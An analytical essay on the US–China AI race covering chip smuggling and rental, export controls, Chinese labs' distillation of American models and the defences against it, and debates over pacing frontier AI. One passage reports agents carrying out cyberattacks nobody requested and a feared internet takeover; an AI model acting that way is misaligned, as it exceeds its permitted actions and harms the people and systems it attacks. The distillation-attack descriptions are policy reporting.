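Smuggling AI chips into China is illegal under American law, but selling them there does not break Chinese law. Epoch AI estimated the scale of the smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports allege went missing outside China, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

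In the largest smuggling case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Enforcement seems to help. After American pressure led Malaysia to require export permits, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

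Renting is now the biggest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company can generally rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring the model home.

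Several bills in Congress would close some of these gaps. The Remote Access Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the SCALE Act would restrict lawful access to advanced American chips and rented computing power. The MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the STOP Shells Act are meant to prevent the diversion of controlled technology. A ban on renting could take effect quickly because the chips are already outside China and their owners could cut off Chinese customers.

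The balance of compute between the United States and China depends heavily on export policy. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large-scale chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses these projections to argue that chip sales could damage the American lead far more than the safety rules under discussion, which might add 1 or 2% to the cost of training.

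### The dispute over export controls

Anthropic believes that export controls are the main thing holding China back. It notes that Chinese AI executives describe the chip shortage as a major constraint and blame the controls for it. Anthropic is an interested party, but Epoch AI also concludes that the controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, by causing a shortage of lithography machines and memory, and how fast each chip can be.

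Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blames the controls for the loss of the company's business in China, which he says has "dropped to zero". He argues that selling more chips there would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In 2025 he claimed that China was "very, very close" behind in computing technology. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was catching up in many respects but denied that China was about to overtake the West.

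Huang is at least partly right about the market. TrendForce expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. It also reports that the restrictions have sped up efforts to build a domestic supply chain. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship more than twice as many chips this year as last year. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, and fixing these could eventually make the chips much more competitive.

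However, Chinese chipmakers can hold most of the domestic market without supplying enough chips. Huawei's total output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's, and many Huawei customers would buy Nvidia chips if they could. The 90% market share probably leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, smuggle in or buy as graphics cards, which would explain why it seems to conflict with the forecast that two-thirds of China's compute will be American.

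When Washington offered China the H200, a better chip than Huawei could make, Beijing turned it down to protect its own industry. This is strong evidence that American sales would not keep China dependent. China had also been investing heavily in chips for years before the export controls began. The controls may still have made it invest more, and production figures can't show how quickly the industry would have grown without them. But so far the controls have clearly deprived China of more compute than its own factories have been able to replace. Nvidia's loss is also smaller than it looks, because American companies are short of chips and would buy most of those that China doesn't.

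### When chips could stop being the limit

According to most forecasts, China will catch up in chip production in the 2030s at the earliest. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Astral Codex Ten puts the end of the chip shortage "sometime in the 2030s" and reports that China's own plan allows ten years to catch up.

In the most detailed forecast, Epoch AI expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. But because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM would still be roughly 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM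 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack processors, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

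All these forecasts compare China's supply with that of a competitor that keeps growing. Under a Western ban, Chinese developers would no longer need to keep up with American ones. They would only need enough compute to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how much that is. China's supply is already substantial in absolute terms. Huawei's production in 2026 exceeds the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had at the end of 2025, although many Chinese companies have to share it and half of the chips have slow memory. Under the optimistic forecast, China would add more than half as much AI compute in 2030 alone as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

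A ban lasting two or three years would probably end while China was still short of chips, especially if export controls remained in force. If the ban continued into the 2030s, the West could not count on that shortage, because by then China might have plenty of chips and plenty of electricity to run them.

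## How much Chinese developers rely on American models

Fast following is any way a developer behind the leader saves effort by using what the leader has already done. ChinaTalk compares it to cycling close behind another rider, which takes less energy at the same speed because there is less wind. If much of Chinese developers' progress comes from fast following, premise 1 is weaker than it looks from their benchmark scores, because a ban would leave them with no new American models to follow.

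### How a follower saves effort

The most disputed kind of fast following is distillation, which means training a model on the recorded outputs of a stronger one. But followers also benefit from knowing which of the leader's ideas worked, because they can skip the ones that failed. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is largely guesswork.

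Chinese developers also learn from American labs' success which goals are worth pursuing. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, according to the newsletter's article *The Imitation Trap*.

Developers who follow the leaders also pay less for some inputs. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks that a model practises on and software scores). Months later, the suppliers often sell the same products more widely and for far less.

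Ideas also spread through published research, gossip and people changing jobs, but these help American companies too. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's parameters. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists espionage among the main ways Chinese developers can make up for their shortage of compute, but there appears to be no public estimate of how much it has contributed.

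Even if a Chinese company understood a new American model on the day of its release, it would still need chips and perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a great deal for themselves.

### Why distillation saves compute

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, introduced distillation in 2015 to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one, according to Quanta Magazine. Ordinary training treated all wrong answers as equally bad. They instead trained the single model to copy the probabilities the group gave each possible answer, so it also learned which wrong answers were nearly right.

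Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it produces, so distillation now often means the simpler practice of prompting one model to produce training data for another, which is how the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described it to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object to Chinese companies doing it with their models because their terms of service forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models.

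Distillation saves compute by replacing trial and error. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a problem many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens (fragments of text). Its developer must generate 2 million tokens to get one solution. A follower can ask the finished model for a solution and get it in about 10,000 tokens, generated on the leader's chips. The potential savings have grown quickly. American companies now use more than half of their compute for RL and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

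DeepSeek has shown how well this can work. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. It also distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Epoch AI gives these results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

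| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest model lost more than half. So a follower still needs enough compute to train and run a fairly large model.

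The amount of data is less of an obstacle. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models.

Distillation has other limits. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. The stronger model's outputs can also interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and sometimes don't improve it, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs its own large-scale RL. Copied solutions give it a much better starting point, but its developer still has to build the training environments and pay for the training.

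### What distillation is worth in months

The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers comes from the Institute for Progress and is described by ChinaTalk. It starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which should put American developers about 13 months ahead if AI capabilities rise with compute as they have in the past. The institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured.

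The estimate can also be expressed in chips. If a 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months, each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months are then equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold increase in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

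The margin of error must be wide, because the institute based its figure for distillation partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which can support very different answers. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into Qwen cut the compute needed several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. At 3.25 months per doubling, a hundredfold saving would be worth more than 21 months and would put Chinese models well ahead of American ones. They are not ahead, so the saving on general capability must be much smaller.

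Epoch AI itself guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times, but less than tenfold. As evidence, it ​cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. By the institute's conversion, a twofold to sixfold saving equals three to eight months, so 6.5 months is plausible but far from certain.

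Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gave the Hindustan Times a similar estimate. The newspaper put the current gap at three to six months, and Khan said it could almost double without distillation. That would mean distillation narrows the gap by nearly three to six months.

The result also depends on the institute's starting figure for the American advantage in compute. If that advantage were ten to one, it would amount to a lead of just under 11 months at the same rate. The measured lead is 6.5 months, so distillation and everything else that helps Chinese developers would account for only about four months.

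Even if a 16-fold compute advantage puts American developers 13 months ahead, subtracting 6.5 months for distillation leaves only the observed 6.5-month lead. ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. If cheap datasets and borrowed ideas are worth several more months, then either distillation is worth less than the institute thinks or American developers have some advantage besides compute, such as better researchers.

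The steady American lead doesn't show how much Chinese developers rely on American models, because either of two causes could produce it. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models stay a few months behind because that is how long it takes to distil an American model and release the result. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which hasn't changed much.

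### The evidence of copying

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, one of the skills in which Chinese models are closest to American ones. That month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

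The alleged scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). On 10 September it reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of almost 3 million a day. The periods overlap, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Anthropic attributed the more than 3,500 accounts involved to a single operation because they all used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

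Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) also describes Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic said it had counted more than 12 million distillation attempts by DeepSeek in 14 days in July. It claimed that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model.

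Two days earlier, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had published a joint advisory on what the NSA called "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reports that the targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

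Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the American government is not neutral either. But three rival American developers have reported the same behaviour, and large-scale copying very likely took place. The number of exchanges shows only how much a company collected, not how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February to be "very mixed", partly because developers often use another company's model for routine work such as cleaning up existing data. The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was more than nine times as large and aimed at Claude's reasoning, so it may well have been more useful.

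The accusation against Alibaba also surprised some observers. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* had argued that smaller companies distil because they lack data, and that China's technology giants have much less need to. It noted that Anthropic had not, at that point, caught any of the giants distilling.

Chinese replies mostly challenge the Americans' motives. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, attributed the June accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. He added that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. China's foreign ministry called a White House memo on the subject "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses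 China of industrial-scale AI theft*.

Tian is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic itself acknowledges. The Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers consider it unethical to train on American models, since American companies built those models on text they took freely from the internet. This fairness argument is serious, but it doesn't make Chinese developers any less dependent on American models.

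According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House has also claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier this year, on distilled data, using banned American chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

### What the countermeasures have achieved

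Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer, which makes failed attempts expensive. According to Anthropic, early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90–99% less data, and the measures might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%.

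Both companies were assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers outside the companies' control offer access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection against copying its coding ability, because customers need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. A follower can run the code to check that it works and then train on it.

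If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the American lead should grow by several months. It seems to have grown this autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* mentions a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips, so it is too early to say how much of the change is due to the defences.

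### Whether scarcity breeds invention

Chinese developers have also invented important methods, many of which make models cheaper to train or run. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long texts take a lot of computation and memory. Kyle Chan told a House committee about DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces both by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Zhipu has adopted it, and Moonshot's version can handle up to a million tokens at a time. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation and scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

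Chinese developers have plenty of talent. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, and a growing share of these graduates stay in China to work. Even Anthropic lists talent among the reasons that Chinese models are close to American ones.

A distilled Chinese model can also be excellent. In April the White House claimed that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber abilities of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

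Some people think the chip shortage makes Chinese developers more inventive. The shortage gives these developers a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and their smaller training runs let them try risky ideas with less compute. An American company may prefer methods it trusts for a huge training run.

Epoch AI doubts that the inventiveness prompted by scarce compute outweighs the disadvantages. American companies have the compute to run far more experiments and the money to hire the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Some inventions save more at a larger scale, which favours whoever has the most chips. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute. If scarcity were the main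 source of invention, at least some of these should have come from companies with less compute.

Chinese inventions also reach American laboratories, often faster than American ones reach China, because Chinese companies publish so much of their work. If both sides adopt an efficiency gain, the ratio between them stays the same. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese ingenuity will close the gap, but it matters less under a ban, because a method that halves the cost of training would bring a Chinese developer closer to superintelligence whether or not Americans could use it too.

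### China's pace with nobody ahead

The 13-month estimate measures China's lag behind a leader that is also advancing, so it is weak evidence of how fast China would advance alone. If distillation works like having four times as many chips, losing it would set Chinese developers back once, by about 6.5 months. They would then continue at roughly their previous pace, provided their compute kept growing as before.

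A ban would slow Chinese developers more if they also depended on America for new methods. Suppose better methods account for half of China's annual progress and two-thirds of those methods are American. Without the American methods, China would advance at two-thirds of its previous speed, so two years of progress would take three. The real proportions are unknown. The slowdown would not begin immediately, because Chinese developers could first learn from the models and research that predate the ban.

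Evidence about developers who are catching up may not apply to a country at the frontier. The compute needed to match an existing capability falls very quickly. Estimates in the debate over *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* vary, but a threefold annual drop is at the low end. Some of that speed comes from distillation, and all of it concerns capabilities that somebody has already shown to be achievable, whereas nobody has shown how to build superintelligence.

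Years of imitation may also have left Chinese companies less prepared to lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. Some Chinese researchers suspect that recursive self-improvement will require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

On the other hand, companies may distil because it is cheap and fast rather than because they have no alternative. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories copied Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own infrastructure. If they could no longer copy American models, they would have a strong reason to build that infrastructure. A ban might also help them recruit, because Chinese researchers stay in the United States partly for the pay and the frontier work, and some would probably go home if that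 work became illegal.

ByteDance is trying to manage without distillation. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, but according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he also said that copying Claude would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which suggests that distillation helps considerably. ByteDance can wait because it earns money elsewhere. If its models eventually catch up with those of Chinese companies that still distil, that would suggest the dependence is temporary. This would be only a partial test, because ByteDance can still read American research and see which American ideas succeed.

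## What each kind of restriction would do to the American lead

If part of China's progress comes from following American developers, an American slowdown also slows China. The lead shrinks only to the extent that the United States slows down more than China does, which depends heavily on the kind of restriction. The safety rules that some American states have passed would delay American developers by a few days, while a longer wait before public release might even increase the lead. A ban with no end date would eventually eliminate any lead.

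### Ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety regulation in November 2025. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Broadly, these would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and a description of how their models should behave, and would forbid them to punish whistleblowers. The companies would also have to test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and to report dangerous results to the government.

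Testing is cheap compared with training. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, while training a model such as GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that the complexity, extra staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and they suggested 1% of training costs overall. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected campaigners to ask for next. If American developers could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the added 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

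The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that a doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, so a 2% rise in training costs would shorten the lead by about three days. Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. A single 10% rise would shorten the lead by two weeks. Ten such rises would multiply training costs by 2.6 and shorten an eight-month lead by four and a half months, or more than half.

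Alexander sympathises with the safety movement and bases his 1% estimate on informal conversations, so it may be too low. But rules like these could decide the race only if it were far too low. The estimate is much less useful for judging rules that force developers to wait, because a compulsory three-month halt delays them by three months even if it costs them little money.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which should make spying harder. Chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander worries more about laws like Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which burdens every school, hospital and small business that uses AI to make decisions. He thinks China hopes to win by adopting AI faster, so rules that discourage Americans from using it could do more damage than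 rules for a few rich developers.

### Delayed release

A government could also make companies hold finished models back for longer while testers looked for dangers. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI concludes that delayed release would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. If fast following is worth about six months to them and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

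The effect looks very different depending on whether the lead is counted from the day an American company finishes a model or the day it goes on sale. Suppose American companies now release a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after that. A law then extends the wait from two months to eight. The table gives the results if Chinese developers don't depend on American releases at all and if they depend on them completely:

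| Situation | Lead counted from release | Lead counted from completion |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month wait | 7 months | 9 months |
| Eight-month wait, China independent | 1 month | 9 months |
| Eight-month wait, China dependent | 7 months | 15 months |

These numbers are only an illustration, but the true lead doesn't shrink in either case. If China is fairly independent, though, the public would see Chinese models almost level with American ones, and many people would probably conclude that the lead had disappeared.

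American companies would also lose sales. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA puede beneficiar* (2026) cites estimates that some Chinese models cost 60–90% less than their American equivalents, and argues that distributing AI widely matters as much as having the most capable model. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

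MTS Live's *America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, American companies could slow progress worldwide without a treaty and keep their lead by continuing to advance internally. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

Delayed release does little to prevent loss of control during development, because companies could keep using their unreleased models to build better ones. Capabilities would grow about as fast as before, so ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing. Spies could also steal a model during the wait, giving China a model that paying customers didn't have.

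### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk's other scenario limits either developers' compute or how far they use AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk considers this the most representative form of pacing. Its analysis builds on work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought on how the United States might pace, and adds the Institute for Progress's estimate of the value of distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

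Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, halving American compute would set the United States back about three months, and giving up three-quarters would set it back six and a half months, which is its whole lead by some estimates. These figures probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers would also have less advanced American models to copy.

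The design of the limit matters as much as its size. If a law cut American compute by half but let it keep growing, the United States would lose three months of its lead only once. If the law set a fixed ceiling, the United States would lose about three more months each time Chinese compute doubled. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's annual output in 2030 would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 level. That is about four doublings, enough to cancel a 16-fold advantage. A fixed ceiling would therefore be safe for a few years at most.

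A government could offset some of the loss by pooling compute. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the president shuts down the trailing American projects and sells most of their compute to the leading company. That company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, so it can slow down for safety work and stay ahead. This also leaves power extremely concentrated in one company.

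The effect of limiting automated research is much harder to estimate. If American companies would otherwise have automated their research first, such a limit would mainly stop the American lead from growing. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could catch up by automating their own research with somewhat weaker models.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would impose no limit until automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. They also want the United States to extend its lead beforehand, to allow time to manage the risks. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly. Waiting for a threshold avoids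 reducing the lead early, but the limit would take effect when AI was accelerating research most, so each month of delay would sacrifice more progress than it does today.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check that they are. He thought pacing was necessary because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, which he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

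He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead.

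This condition is hard to reconcile with the benefit he hopes for. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless China slowed down too or the lead grew, a one-year delay would use up a twelve-month lead, and a two-year delay would far exceed it.

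Amodei hopes to widen the American lead through tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years could also make it easier to negotiate limits with Beijing later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But China can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* cites China's control of rare earths and quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings on how many components of American data centres come from China.

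*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The law would also require embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further.

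The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares it to a control rod that keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. If every new generation of models came a full 90 days late and China kept its old pace, an eight-month lead would be gone by the third generation. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

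Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

### Critics on both sides

Some critics say the United States cannot give up any of its lead because the lead is so small. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that the country was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. 80,000 Hours replies to Sacks that a small lead is a weaker reason to hurry if China keeps up largely with American help. Alexander also accuses Sacks of inconsistency for citing the race with China to oppose safety rules while working to dismantle the controls on chip sales to China.

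A rule that depends on the size of the lead would also be hard to apply. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Careful estimates of the lead differ by several months, about as much as the slowdown would shorten it, so a cautious government would have to plan around a low estimate. Bauschard adds that one country can have the best model while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles, so the law would have to specify which lead counts.

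Other critics distrust Amodei's motives or the officials he would empower. Hot Air argues that the regulation would depend on institutions with close ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, said that established companies would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. If he is right, fewer American companies would compete at the frontier, and the lead would depend on them.

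Supporters of a ban think pacing does too little. Casar answered the November essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026)). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports most of Amodei's principles but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He reports that AI companies are not giving embedded evaluators all the access they promised. He also believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially because China would find it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. He therefore thinks the United States has room to slow down more.

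### How long an eight-month lead would last

A simple model, based on assumptions rather than measurements, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the lead is eight months and the West slows to a fraction *r* of its old pace, where *r* = 0 is a full stop. A share *s* of China's pace is independent of the West's, and the rest rises and falls in proportion to it. China then moves at a fraction *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of its old pace.

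The lead shrinks at the difference between the two speeds, which simplifies to *s*(1 − *r*). It therefore lasts 8 ÷ [*s*(1 − *r*)] months:

| Western pace | China's pace all its own (*s* = 1) | Half its own (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop (*r* = 0) | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half pace (*r* = 0.5) | 16 months | 32 months |

If the West slows to half pace, its lead lasts twice as long as if it stops, but it puts off only half as much progress each month. The total delay by the time China catches up is therefore the same, 8 ÷ *s* months, whatever the value of *r*. The West can postpone dangerous capabilities by eight months before it loses its lead if China is fully independent, and by 16 months if half of China's pace is its own.

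With an eight-month lead, Amodei's extra year would require *s* to be at most two-thirds, and two years would require at most one-third. Nobody has measured *s*. Two-thirds is plausible if American methods account for about a third of China's progress. One-third would mean China depends on the United States for most of its progress, which is hard to believe given how many methods Chinese developers have invented.

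Three things could make the model badly wrong. The first is that Chinese developers could keep copying AI models that American companies had already released, and might not slow down much until they caught up. In that case the lead would last about eight months even if *s* were 0.5. Cutting off access would help, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or a published paper. Hiding a model's reasoning isn't a complete defence either. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the results.

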